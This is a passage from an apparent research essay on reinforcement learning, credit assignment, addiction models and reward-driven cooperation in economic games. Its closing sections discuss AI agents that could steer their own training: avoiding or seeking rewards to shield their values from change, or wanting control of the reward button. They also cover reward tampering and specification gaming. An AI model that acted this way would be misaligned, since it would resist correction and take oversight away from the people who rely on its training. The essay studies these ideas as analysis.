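This result is in the direction Lorell needs, but it differs from what he assumes. Both games paid in money, so the social game tested how well people learn which person pays, not how strongly the pleasure of company reinforces seeking it. In the machine game, people gave credit to the wrong machines rather than failing to give it, and the brain's prediction-error signals were about as strong in both games.

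Which strategy wins can depend on whether misdirected credit disappears or goes to the other strategy. Suppose, though Lamba and colleagues didn't test this, that WIRE kept 0.54 of its credit and SOCIAL kept 0.74. If the rest disappeared, a learner that adds up credit would give WIRE 16.2 units for a day of drugs and SOCIAL 7.4 for a day with friends, so WIRE would win. If the rest went to the other strategy instead, WIRE would end up with 18.8 units and SOCIAL with 21.2. SOCIAL would then win because it received credit for pleasure that the drug produced.

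That result doesn't hold for a learner that corrects its own errors, and the rule that Lamba and colleagues used does correct them. That rule spreads the prediction error, which shrinks to zero once both estimates are accurate. If the learner keeps trying both options, the estimates still settle at 30 and 10 as long as the two values of c add up to more than 1, as 0.54 and 0.74 do. Applied directly to this model, the imprecision that Lamba and colleagues measured would therefore slow the rise of drug-taking but not prevent it.

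One of the journal's reviewers doubted that the result had much to do with social learning, because the partners were faces while the machines differed only in colour, and people may learn faster about more complex and meaningful stimuli. The reviewer asked for new experiments or the removal of all language about social and non-social learning, and the editors made this one of their two main concerns. Lamba and colleagues replied that they had run a similar comparison on 354 people in 2020, using coloured silhouettes as partners and coloured machines, and that people had still adapted faster to the partners. They also added a caveat to the published paper.

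The reply helps, but the 2020 result it cites concerns how quickly people adapted, which isn't quite the same as how precisely they assigned credit. Another possible explanation is that the researchers told participants their partners were real people who had already decided how much to return, and most of us expect a person to be fairly consistent and a slot machine to be unpredictable. In that case the advantage would come from beliefs about causes, and a drug user also knows what caused the high. It wouldn't require a brain mechanism specialized for social life.

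An experiment on mice comes closer to Lorell's two strategies. In *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction against Reacquisition/Reexpression of Cocaine Conditioned Place Preference*, researchers taught mice to prefer a compartment where they had received cocaine. Four 15-minute sessions with another mouse, in a place without cocaine, reversed the preference and protected the mice against a brief return to the drug. Four more 15-minute sessions with cocaine switched the preference back. A single session of either kind was not enough to change the preference.

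Social contact and cocaine thus needed the same number of sessions to overcome each other. A strong reward that is credited only some of the time can teach as fast as a weak one that is credited every time, so this result doesn't show that the mouse brain credits the two equally reliably. To find out whether it does, an experiment would have to measure the size of each reward separately from how fast the animal learns from it, which is hard to do for cocaine and social contact.

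### Drugs that produce the learning signal

Addictive drugs act on the brain's learning machinery directly, which makes them an unlikely victim of bad wiring. Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), built a model in which drugs receive too much credit. He started from temporal-difference learning, a method in which the learner compares each moment's reward and prospects with what it expected a moment earlier. Leaving out delays and later rewards, the prediction error δ for an ordinary reward is

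δ = R − V

As the estimate V approaches R, the error shrinks to zero and learning stops. Redish proposed that cocaine adds a surge of dopamine, D, that no amount of learning can cancel:

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

However high the estimate gets, the error never falls below D, so every dose raises the estimate further. In Redish's simulations, the drug brings an ordinary reward of 1 and a surge, D, of 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1, chosen here as an example, the drug's value climbs to 1 in about 36 doses, much as the value of a natural reward would. After that, each dose adds 0.0025, and the value passes 2 after about 400 more. This matches his account of how addiction develops, in which people first take the drug because it is rewarding and the small uncancelled surge gradually makes their use compulsive.

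The extra value also spreads to earlier steps, just as holding a can with the bin in view came to have value for the trash robot. If Redish is right, the growing value of a dose would spread to buying the drug and then to phoning the dealer, so credit would reach the drug-taking strategy very effectively.

When the two models are combined, Lorell's faulty wiring helps little. If one dose in five leads to an update and the others change nothing, the climb from 1 to 2 still happens, but takes about 2,000 doses instead of 400. The drug's value stays low, at around 0.2, only if the other four doses count as disappointments.

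Redish's δ is not pleasure, and in his model a person can end up choosing a less rewarding drug over larger rewards. Lorell assumes that credit is proportional to pleasure except when signals go missing, so his model doesn't allow for a drug that someone takes more and more while enjoying it no more than before. Lorell's model might still suit drugs that are pleasant without producing a surge of this kind.

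Redish called it "highly unlikely" that values grow forever. Biological compensation probably limits the effect, and when he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulations behaved much the same. In his model, a large enough alternative reward can still outweigh the drug, though less easily as use continues. He suggests that this is why vouchers that reward people for staying off drugs work, but only partly.

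Redish's model makes an unusual prediction about blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and the experimenter then adds a light to the tone, the rat learns almost nothing about the light, because there is no prediction error left to drive learning. In the model, cocaine always produces a prediction error, so a rat should keep learning about the light if the reward is cocaine.

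An experiment that Keiflin and Janak describe supports the mechanism. Researchers taught rats that a tone predicted sucrose, then added a cue light. While some of the rats drank the sucrose, the researchers made their dopamine neurons fire with a separate pulse of light inside the brain. These rats later went to the sucrose port when they saw the cue light alone. Rats whose dopamine neurons were made to fire between trials mostly ignored it. An artificial burst of dopamine at the right moment can therefore create learning even when the reward is fully expected. Keiflin and Janak noted, however, that nobody had explicitly tested whether errors of this kind drive drug addiction.

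Results with actual drugs are less favorable to Redish's model. Lehmann and colleagues cite studies in which blocking still occurred when the reward was an addictive drug. They also cite evidence that animals press a lever less when a drug reward is smaller than expected, which suggests that drugs can be disappointing. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) revises the approach by adding the assumption that long-term use makes the brain's reward system less sensitive, and that version allows for blocking with cocaine. However, some recordings from rats trained to associate a signal with cocaine fit Redish's model. Dopamine rose both at the signal and at the drug, as his model predicts, whereas an expected natural reward produces dopamine mostly at the signal.

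Lehmann and colleagues then tested what they regard as the central prediction, that dopamine neurons should come to respond more strongly to cues for drugs than to cues for natural rewards. They taught rats that one tone meant sucrose, another meant the opioid remifentanil and a third meant nothing. The 21 dopamine neurons they compared responded about equally to the sucrose and remifentanil tones, even though rats worked harder for the drug when they had to press a lever. A second experiment compared water with water plus remifentanil. Most of the rats that had received the drug checked the right port faster after its cue than after the cue for water, but their dopamine response to the drug's cue was only slightly larger. Rats that had never had the drug showed a similar slight difference in dopamine response.

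In rats with a history of opioids, dopamine neurons did respond more strongly to almost everything, including cues for sucrose and water. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the drug amplifies reward learning as a whole, at least in places where the animal takes it. If so, the drug would increase the credit given to friendship as well as to drug-taking. Multiplying Xw and Xs by the same number doesn't change which of p · Xw and Xs is larger, so a general increase would not affect whether Lorell's conclusion holds.

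This is strong evidence against the simple version of Redish's model, but it doesn't refute it. Nearly all the rats were male, and the researchers did not swap the cues between rewards, so differences between the sounds could have hidden an effect. They recorded the firing of dopamine neurons, which may not match the amount of dopamine those neurons release. They also used an opioid, whereas Redish built his model mainly around cocaine, though he expected it to extend to heroin and nicotine.

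Redish soon took a broader view. *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) treats addiction as a malfunction of decision-making, which allows for causes other than a surge of dopamine. Research on gambling suggests he was right to broaden his view. *Disordered gambling*, a review of addiction without drugs, describes tests of the 2004 model in humans as "more equivocal" than those in animals. It also notes that the model seems to give drugs a unique power to create addiction, although gambling involves no drug.

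Gambling is also hard to explain with Lorell's model. People in the study by Lamba and colleagues assigned credit less precisely to slot machines, yet some people play them compulsively.

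## How reinforcement can sustain or erode prosocial behaviour

Lorell's model assumes that seeing a friend feels good, but helping a friend often doesn't. Someone who helps a friend move furniture gives up a free Saturday and gets a sore back. Reinforcement should weaken behaviour that is more unpleasant than rewarding, so it is puzzling that people who learn from reward keep helping each other.

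Helping could survive for three reasons. It may be rewarding in itself, if the friend's gratitude feels good. It may bring a reward later, if the friend helps with the next move. Or it may have become a habit while it was rewarded, and continue after the rewards stop. More accurate credit assignment would strengthen help that brings reward, now or later, but weaken a habit that no longer brings any.

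### When helping is itself rewarding

Byrnes thinks the reward functions evolution gave people include one he calls "approval reward". It makes people feel good when someone they like or admire seems pleased with them, and bad when that person seems displeased. He thinks imagined approval has the same effect, so a person can feel proud of a kindness nobody saw. The drive is innate, but different groups approve of different things, so each person has to learn what wins approval.

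A child may learn prosocial behaviour through a parent's approval, but the parent won't always be there to give it. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) models how the lesson could last. A simulated agent can turn or move forward on a five-by-five grid with three blocks in its way. A simulated caregiver gives it a reward of 0.4 whenever it reaches a green square. Each step forward subtracts 0.045, and nothing else affects its reward. Leaving out discounting, a trip of five steps forward to a green square totals 0.4 − 0.225 = 0.175 while the caregiver is present and −0.225 once the caregiver has gone.

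Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the agent with a policy gradient method for 6,000 episodes, then removed the caregiver and continued training. The agent soon stopped going to the green square. This is the expected result of reinforcement, because walking now brought only a penalty, while turning on the spot brought none.

They then gave the agent an internal substitute for the caregiver. This was a second neural network, separate from the policy, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the agent's situation and action. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions took the place of the missing rewards:

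U = Rₑ + c · Rₛ + (1 − c) · Rᵢ

U is the total reward the agent learns from, Rₑ is the reward or penalty from the environment, Rₛ is the caregiver's reward and Rᵢ is the internal substitute. The switch c is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the green square with no measurable loss in performance. After training with one block on the grid, it also continued learning on grids with five blocks, using only its internal reward. It did significantly better there than an agent that had stopped learning, and about as well as one that still had the caregiver.

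In another experiment, a second agent was trying to reach the green square, but a boulder blocked its path and only the learner could move it. The caregiver rewarded the learner when the other agent arrived. The learner began to help, and after the caregiver left, it kept helping in new grids if it had the internal substitute and stopped if it didn't.

The internal substitute has to be accurate, though. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent collected more and more internal reward after the caregiver left but reached the green square less often. In one example it went round in loops to which the network mistakenly assigned high reward. This is specification gaming of a reward the agent produces itself. They also point out a subtler risk. A caregiver might naturally reward the agent for moving the boulder, since its part in helping ends there, and a simple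 learner would then come to value moving boulders whether or not this helped anybody. In the same way, a child who is praised for saying sorry could come to value apologising whether or not it helps anybody.

The model shows that a learned internal reward can sustain helping, but it partly assumes this result because the internal network stops learning when the caregiver leaves. Nothing then corrects the network, so it rewards helping indefinitely. The agent without the network treats an absent caregiver as a reward of zero, while the agent with it supplies the reward the caregiver would have given. The simulation doesn't show which of these a human brain does. It also starts with an agent that already finds the caregiver's feedback rewarding, so the agent needs something like Byrnes's approval reward from the start.

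As with the trash robot, the reward alone doesn't determine the motive. Someone whose kindness to a friend earns approval could come to care about the friend, the approval or the warm feeling.

### How two selfish learners can stumble into cooperation

Helping can also survive because other people respond to it. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 1 more in that round, whatever the other player does.

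In 2002 the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache studied what happens when both players learn from their own payoffs. They used the Bush-Mosteller model, a learning rule from the 1950s. The learner has an aspiration, which is the lowest payoff it treats as satisfactory. A payoff above the aspiration makes the learner more likely to repeat the action it chose, and a payoff below makes it less likely to. The size of the effect depends on s, which is the payoff minus the aspiration, divided by the largest gap possible between the two in the game. If the aspiration is 2 and the possible payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, the largest gap is 2 and the s values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.

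If q is the probability of the action the learner has just taken and l is the learning rate, then

q ← q + (1 − q) · l · s, if s is positive

q ← q + q · l · s, if s is negative

Suppose l is 0.5 and each player starts with an even chance of cooperating. After one round, the outcomes are as follows.

| What happened | Learner's payoff | s | New chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
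| Both defected | 1 | −0.5 | 0.625 |
| Learner exploited partner | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Partner exploited learner | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |

When both players defect, the result disappoints them and they become more likely to cooperate. If one defects while the other cooperates, both become less likely to cooperate, because the defector is pleased with the result and the cooperator is disappointed.

With these numbers, two players who start with the same chance of cooperating always have equal chances. That chance moves a quarter of the way towards 1 when their choices match and halves when they differ. If both start at 50%, matches and mismatches are equally likely, so the average change is 0.5 × 0.125 − 0.5 × 0.25 = −0.0625. Cooperation therefore tends to fall towards about 37%, where the rises and falls balance on average.

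A run of matches can get the pair out of this trap by chance. Five matches in a row from an even start have a probability of about 8% and raise each player's chance of cooperating to 88%. Ten in a row have a probability of about 4% and raise it to 97%. By then the players nearly always match because they nearly always cooperate, and there is about an 80% chance that the run never ends. A single mismatch would drop both players back to about 49%, but with no limit on the number of rounds, they will eventually lock into cooperation, usually after dozens of broken runs. Macy and Flache call this stochastic collusion.

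The players learn to cooperate through a mistake in credit assignment. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1, while the partner's cooperation raises it by 3. Each player credits the whole payoff to its own choice. If it worked out how much its own choice contributed within the round, it would defect.

Over several rounds, however, the mistake is sensible. Suppose one player defects once when both have a 97% chance of cooperating. The defector will usually gain 1, but the partner's chance of cooperating falls by about 0.49, so the defector loses an average of about 0.49 × 3 = 1.5 in the next round alone. Neither player can foresee this loss, but a learner that traced rewards across rounds would have a selfish reason to cooperate, at least while it expected to meet the same partner again.

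The result depends a lot on the players' aspiration level and learning rate. If the aspiration were below 1, mutual defection would satisfy both players, and they could get stuck there. If it were above 3, even mutual cooperation would disappoint them, and cooperation couldn't last. Slow learners also need a much longer run of lucky coordination. With a learning rate of 0.5, seven rounds of mutual cooperation in a row raise each player's chance of cooperating from 37% to above 90%, but with a rate of 0.05 it takes 73.

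The aspiration works like the baseline in a policy gradient, except that it stays fixed. If it rose to 3 as the players got used to mutual cooperation, cooperating would stop being reinforced, while an accidental defection would earn 1 more than expected. In a policy gradient, the average update always favours defection when the partner's behaviour is held fixed, because defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. A learner that takes small steps will therefore usually end up defecting. So the Bush-Mosteller pair shows that reinforcement can sustain cooperation without any concern for the partner, but not that it usually will.

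### Helping out of habit

Cooperation that began because it benefited the cooperator could continue in situations where it doesn't. In 2009, neuroscientists at University College London argued that this is a source of real altruism, which they defined as help that requires a sacrifice and never brings the helper a benefit in return. They based their argument on the brain having several systems for choosing actions.

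*Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) uses the same division to organise theories of why people help. The goal-directed system predicts the consequences of each action and picks the best action. The habitual system repeats whatever has worked in similar situations. The Pavlovian system produces inborn responses, such as approaching food or withdrawing from pain, which conditioning can attach to new cues.

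Researchers tell the goal-directed and habitual systems apart by making a reward unappealing. They train rats to press a lever for sweetened water, then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing the lever, but rats with a lot of training keep pressing it even though they no longer want the water. Their habit reflects how well pressing has worked in the past, but doesn't include any information about the water it produces.

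Two people who play the prisoner's dilemma many times might at first cooperate because each expects the other to cooperate in return. After enough successful rounds, cooperating could become automatic. If the partner triggers this habit, the person would cooperate with that partner in other games too. If the type of game triggers it, they would cooperate even with strangers they will never meet again.

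The argument from University College London also covers people who learn by watching others. A newcomer sees that successful people are kind to those they deal with, but doesn't see the favours that come back years later. The newcomer may copy the behaviour, or may try to infer its goal and conclude that successful people are aiming at the happiness of others, since that so often comes before success. The successful people may have valued a partner's happiness only as a means to their own gain, but the newcomer adopts it as a goal. This second route is especially relevant to why learning from reward does not always produce reward-seekers, because a learner looking for reward ends up caring about something else through a reasonable inference from incomplete information.

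Natural selection may leave such damaging mistakes in place because it shapes how people learn more than what they learn. A learner that occasionally makes them can still do better than one with a fixed rule for every social situation.

A habit of helping would still fade if helping were never rewarded. Habits don't respond to a change in what their reward is worth, but they do change with the rewards a person receives. Suppose a person's stored value for helping is 3, refusing is worth 1, and helping now earns nothing. If each experience moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the result, it falls below 1 after 11 unrewarded favours. The habit can last much longer if rewarded and unrewarded favours are mixed and the person doesn't distinguish between them. If a third or more of favours still earn 3, the average is at least 1, and helping everyone remains at least as good as helping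 no one. On this account, altruism towards strangers depends on most people having enough repeated dealings to sustain it, and on their not distinguishing those from one-off dealings.

An inborn response would be harder to erode. Gęsiarz and Crockett describe experiments in which animals learn to approach a cue that comes with food. The experimenters then deliver food only if the animal stays away from the cue. The animals keep approaching it for thousands of trials without getting any food. If some human helping is inborn, reinforcement may barely change it.

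Proponents of the argument acknowledged in 2009 that the evidence that habits control social behaviour was mostly indirect. They pointed out that simple reinforcement models predict behaviour well in many economic games. They also suggested a direct test using games with a known last round. A selfish player has no reason to cooperate at the end of such a game, so if cooperation becomes a habit, longer games should produce more cooperation in the final rounds.

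### Public-goods games

Experiments with public-goods games are the main evidence that learning from reward destroys prosocial behaviour. Each player receives some money every round and can put any part of it into a group fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the players. In a group of three, a typical rule returns 0.4 coins to every member for each coin contributed. A player who contributes 20 coins gets 8 back, a loss of 12, while the other two gain 8 each. Each player therefore earns the most by contributing nothing, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

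Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, collected data from 237 public-goods games in 129 studies, with 17,940 participants. On average, people contributed 49% of their endowment in the first round, and contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round.

Many economists attribute this decline to conditional cooperation. On this view, most people are willing to contribute if others do, and they cut back when they discover that some players contribute little. Burton-Chellew and West favour a different explanation, which they call confused learning. In their account, players want to earn money but don't understand at first that contributing loses it, and they gradually learn this from their payoffs.

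The explanations make different predictions about how fast contributions should fall. It is hard to learn what a contribution costs if other players' choices have a much bigger effect on the payoff. Burton-Chellew and West measure this with a player's influence, the share of the possible range of payoffs that the player controls:

influence = |1 − m| / (|1 − m| + m(N − 1))

N is the size of the group and m is the return to each player per coin contributed. In the group of three above, a player's own choice can change their payoff by 12 coins and the others' choices can change it by 16, so influence is 12/28, or 43%. In a group of 12 with the same return, the others can change it by 88 coins, and influence falls to 12%. In a group of three with a return of 0.8, influence is 11%. Influence in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier is 25%, which helps explain how Macy and Flache's learners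 can be mistaken about what cooperation earns.

Burton-Chellew and West tested these three set-ups on 216 people. Each round, participants could put up to 20 virtual coins into a "black box", which returned an uncertain amount. They didn't know that the box connected them to other participants in a public-goods game, and at most five wrote anything afterwards that suggested a social experiment. In the set-up with 43% influence, contributions fell from 46% to 15% over 16 rounds. In the other two, they ended at just over 50%, with no sign of learning.

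People in the harder set-ups needed more time to lower their contributions. In *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (2022), Burton-Chellew and West replaced the hidden players with computers that chose at random and compared games of 16 and 40 rounds. In the group of 12, average final contributions were 9.7 coins in the 16-round game and 5.4 in the 40-round game. In the group of three with the higher return, they were 9.4 and 6.2.

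In the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster where players had more influence over their own payoffs. This influence explained the differences between games better than any model of fairness or generosity that Burton-Chellew and West tried. It mattered less when players could see what others earned, presumably because they could then see directly that players who contributed less earned more. The comparison used group averages, though, so we can't tell from it what any individual was trying to do.

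Another test changes the rules so that contributing everything is best for the player as well as the group. Generous players and selfish players who understand the game should both contribute everything. In ten such games, with 255 participants, people at first contributed only about 66% of what they could. Holding back reduced their own earnings as well as their group's, so generosity can't explain it, although spite might.

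People start ordinary games by contributing about half of their coins, but they also put about half into the black box, which has no visible social purpose. Their generous start in ordinary games therefore may not reflect a habit of cooperation that they bring from daily life and then lose in the laboratory. In an earlier experiment that Burton-Chellew and West describe, contributions in the black box and in the ordinary game followed almost the same path, and about 4% of people still contributed everything in the final round of each.

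### Separating payoffs from other players' choices

Players in public-goods games usually see both their own payoffs and what others contributed, so it is hard to tell which they respond to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) separated the two in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*. They put 616 participants in Switzerland into groups of four for nine rounds. After each round, some participants saw only their own earnings, some only the others' contributions, some both and some neither.

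Contributions fell from 49% to 18% among people who saw only their earnings, and from 47% to 29% among those who saw only the others' contributions. The decline in the second group was not significantly faster than among people who saw neither. When people saw their earnings as well as the others' contributions, the decline was 1.5 percentage points a round faster than when they saw only the contributions, although a player who understood the rules could have calculated the earnings from the contributions. This difference is hard to explain if players understand the game and respond only to how generous the others are.

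Before the main game, participants had played one round with computers. Contributing in that round helped nobody, yet 82% of people contributed something, and the average contribution was 41%. When asked later about their motives when playing with humans, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves. Another 6% wanted to earn more than others, 28% wanted to avoid unequal outcomes, and 12% wanted the group to earn as much as possible, even at a cost to themselves. These answers support Burton-Chellew and Guérin's claim that most players are selfish, but a large minority, 40%, chose one of the last two motives.

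The experiment also gives a limited test of whether real groups come to cooperate by chance, as Macy and Flache's simulated pairs do. Of the 40 groups that saw only their earnings, just one cooperated more at the end than at the start. But the experiment lasted only nine rounds, and even a simulated pair usually goes through dozens of short-lived runs of cooperation before one lasts. A group of four also has more people to coordinate.

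Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015), by Burton-Chellew, Nax and West, compared several rules for how players adjust their contributions and found that the best fit was a rule in which players try to increase their own income. Huck, Leutgeb and Oprea (2017), in *Payoff information hampers the evolution of cooperation*, found that people in a competitive game became less cooperative in the long run if they had information about their own payoffs. Burton-Chellew and Guérin report that *The stability of conditional cooperation* (2020) found that people's apparent preference for matching others' contributions weakens with experience. This is evidence against the view that the preference is stable and only people's beliefs about others change.

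### Are the players really confused?

Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023), in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*, tested whether people contribute because they don't know the most profitable strategy. Their 93 students played in groups of three. The researchers told about half of them that contributing nothing would earn them the most whatever the others did, and explained why. Over ten rounds, these students still contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 coins, compared with 9.1 among those who received the standard instructions. The difference was not statistically significant.

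The sample was small. Granulo and colleagues calculated that a simple comparison would have reliably detected only a drop of at least about 3.4 coins, more than a third of the usual contribution, although adjusting for players' beliefs and stated preferences lowered this threshold to 1.6. So the explanation may have had some effect. But people who knew that contributing would cost them money still gave away over a third of their coins, which confusion about the best strategy doesn't easily explain.

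In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to pass a quiz about the game before playing. By their measure, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other then misunderstood the game. The researchers concluded that people contribute because they care about others or about fairness, and suggested that people may contribute when playing with computers because they follow social norms.

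Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, replied that 74% of the participants in the second study still got a different question wrong after passing the quiz. That question, from earlier work by Burton-Chellew and his co-authors, asks whether a player who wants to earn as much as possible should take the others' contributions into account. The correct answer is no, since contributing nothing always earns the most. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, also rejected the conclusion. In *Reply to Strømland et al*, Wang and colleagues maintained that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

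This dispute is partly about what counts as understanding. A person can calculate every payoff in a quiz and still not notice that one choice is always best. They may also find the question confusing, because in daily life it usually makes sense to consider what others do. Learning from payoffs causes part of the decline in contributions, since people who are shown their earnings reduce their contributions faster. But some of the giving seems deliberate, since the students in Munich gave money away after reading exactly what it would cost them.

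These experiments also pay players only in money, which may be a small part of the reward a brain learns from. A player who enjoys being generous may get more reward from contributing than from keeping the coins, and reinforcement would then sustain that player's contributions. Anonymous games played on computers do little to support this enjoyment, because nobody can thank the player or think well of them.

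The effect of approval alone may also fade. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* argues that people treat signs of disapproval as clues about which behaviour will benefit them, and stop responding when the disapproval has no consequences. It cites research in churches, where reputational signals that carried no real information raised donations only temporarily. If approval were a strong reward in its own right, the effect should have lasted longer. However, strangers' approval may matter much less than approval from the friends and admired people Byrnes has in mind.

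## Why the most rewarding option may never be tried

In a public-goods game, the more profitable choice is on the screen in every round and trying it costs nothing, so people can learn about it from their payoffs within a few rounds. By contrast, most people have never taken heroin, so its reward, however large, has never strengthened anything in them. The same is true of a trash robot that has never touched its reward button. Yet some mathematical results seem to show that a good enough learner must end up choosing the most rewarding option.

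### A guarantee and its condition

Value iteration is a standard method for finding the policy that earns the most reward. It gives every situation s a value, V(s), and keeps updating these values:

V(s) ← the highest value of r + γV(s′) over all available actions

Here r is the immediate reward for an action, and s′ is the situation the action leads to. Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 10 now or walk ten steps to a reward of 100, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The first round of updates gives a value of 90 to the situation one step from the large reward. The second gives 81 to the situation two steps away. After ten rounds, the large reward adds 100 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 35, to the value of setting off. This is more than 10, so the agent starts walking. It would still do so if the large reward were up to 21 steps away.

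Turner replaces the large reward with drugs. If cocaine on the other side of the world is rewarding enough, value iteration will eventually send the agent to get it. He thinks this should make us suspicious of the guarantee, because our own learning doesn't force us to go and get it.

The guarantee holds only if the calculation covers every relevant situation and action. Value iteration meets this condition because it starts with a complete map of the environment, including the rewards. A learner without a map has to keep trying every action in every situation, and Turner points out that real learners don't. An AI that tried everything even once would quickly destroy itself. Byrnes gives the example of dropping an anvil on your own head. He adds that perfect exploration would mean taking cocaine many times, and reinforcement would then lead to addiction.

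Policy gradients have the same limitation. Suppose the trash robot earns 100 presses a day by cleaning and would earn 1,000 by sitting on the button, but has a one-in-a-million chance of spending any given day on the button. The average push towards the button is this chance times the extra reward, or 0.000001 × 900 = 0.0009. The robot has a 99% chance of never sitting on the button in 10,000 days.

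Relying on this average is very risky, however, because nearly every day produces no push towards the button, but a single day of pressing it would produce an enormous one. With a step size of 0.1, that day would raise the score for button-pressing by 90 relative to cleaning, and a rise of about 14 is enough to make the two equally likely. Unless the algorithm limited the size of its updates, the robot would then press the button practically every day. Turner advises keeping the button away from an AI until it can foresee the effects of pressing it, just as parents should keep cocaine out of a crib.

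### How one bad experience can hide a good option

A learner can also miss the most rewarding option after trying it. Learners repeat what has worked, so they stop gathering information about anything that began badly. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the hot stove effect. They offer it as an explanation for why people and organisations often avoid risk and change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a hot one, or even a cold one.

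Suppose a learner keeps an average of its results for each option and always picks the option with the higher average. One option always pays 5. The other pays either 24 or −10 with equal odds, so it is worth 7 on average. Half the time, the learner's first try of the risky option brings −10. That option's average then falls below 5, and the learner never goes back to it.

A learner that wins on its first try can still give up on the risky option. If it wins 24 and then gets −10 twice, its average is 1.3, below the sure 5, so another eighth of learners give up after the third try. If we also count later runs of bad luck, about 84% of learners end up choosing the sure 5 for good.

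A learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result does even worse. Its estimate can't stay above 24, and from there eight bad results in a row would take it below 5. With no limit on the number of tries, such a run will eventually happen, so every learner of this kind will give up on the better option.

This happens because learners keep choosing options they overrate, which lets them correct the mistake, but stop trying options they underrate. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that choose an option less often after a bad result but don't abandon it. Suppose everyone tries the risky option once, then those who get −10 try it once more and those who get 24 try it nine more times. On average, the unlucky group will rate it at −1.5 and the lucky group at 8.7. The average rating across both groups is 3.6, well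 below the true value of 7, even though nobody gave up after the first try.

The hot stove effect could explain why someone whose first experience of a drug was unpleasant never takes it again. Lorell's learner has a similar problem if the signal from its first dose goes missing. But the effect steers learners away from options that sometimes disappoint, so it does little to explain why they would miss a drug that feels wonderful every time. It also isn't specific to drugs, since an awkward first party could put someone off parties for years. It therefore doesn't explain why learners would miss drugs more often than friendship.

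### Refusing a reward in advance

People can also decide not to try something because they expect to like it. Turner thinks this is the main reason people don't wirehead. They come to care about particular things, such as dogs, and can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring about those things. Similarly, a robot that wants clean floors may realise that pressing its reward button would strengthen its tendency to press the button, and that it would later leave trash lying around, so it has a reason not to press it.

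In the earlier example, a drug yields 30 units of pleasure a day and a friend yields 10. Suppose a person correctly expects that one dose would lead them to take the drug every day for the next 1,000 days. Over that time, the drug would yield 30,000 units and the friend 10,000. But if the person now cares about friendship and gives no weight to the drug's pleasure, they value a future with friends at 10,000 and a future on the drug at zero. So they can refuse the drug even though they believe it would feel better.

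The refusal depends on the person foreseeing that they would keep taking the drug. If they wrongly expect to stop after one dose, trying it seems to mean missing only one evening with a friend, and curiosity might be enough to make up for that.

Byrnes describes a second obstacle, which doesn't require foresight. He has never taken cocaine, and although he knows it would give him intense feelings, imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved. He thinks the brain's credit assignment responds strongly to direct experience but only weakly to what people hear or read. On this view, people get addicted to cocaine by taking it, not by reading about it, and someone who has never tried a drug feels little temptation to take it.

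Byrnes disagreed with Turner's other critics about how far an AI system can protect its goals by deliberately avoiding certain situations. He imagined an agent that first meets situations where completing the task and earning reward go together. It might come to want the task, the reward or both, and he considers it hard to predict which. If it mostly wants the task and understands its own training, it can then avoid situations where the two no longer go together.

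A participant in the discussion objected that what earns reward may differ slightly from the intended task in almost every situation. For example, developers train chatbots on human ratings, and a chatbot might nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like, so it would have no single temptation to avoid. Byrnes replied that a small advantage in reward doesn't always decide the outcome, because regularisation, which includes techniques that keep a network simple, can favour a policy that earns slightly less. That is possible, but it is a different defence from deliberate avoidance, which works best when the dangerous reward comes from one recognisable source, such as a drug or a button.

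Foresight can even lead an agent to seek reward in order to protect what it values. Another participant described an agent that likes raspberries but expects more reward for picking blueberries. It could avoid blueberries so that it doesn't learn to like them, or pick them so that training doesn't change it. Byrnes thought the right choice depends on how the agent learns. If each reward strengthens whatever the agent was doing, as he thinks happens in the brain, the agent should avoid blueberries. If training instead compares whole policies by their total reward after each episode, the agent should pick blueberries to preserve its policy, including its taste for raspberries.

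An agent that values something other than reward may also want to control the reward button. Turner quotes the researcher Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want this control so it could prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Pope regards this as power-seeking, not reward-seeking. It would still be a serious problem for the people relying on the button.

### Two ways to judge the future

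The argument for refusal assumes an agent that judges possible futures by its present values. A planner that simply adds up the reward signals it will receive would do the opposite. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, set out the difference in two formulas. At time k, the first planner chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

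and the second chooses actions to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

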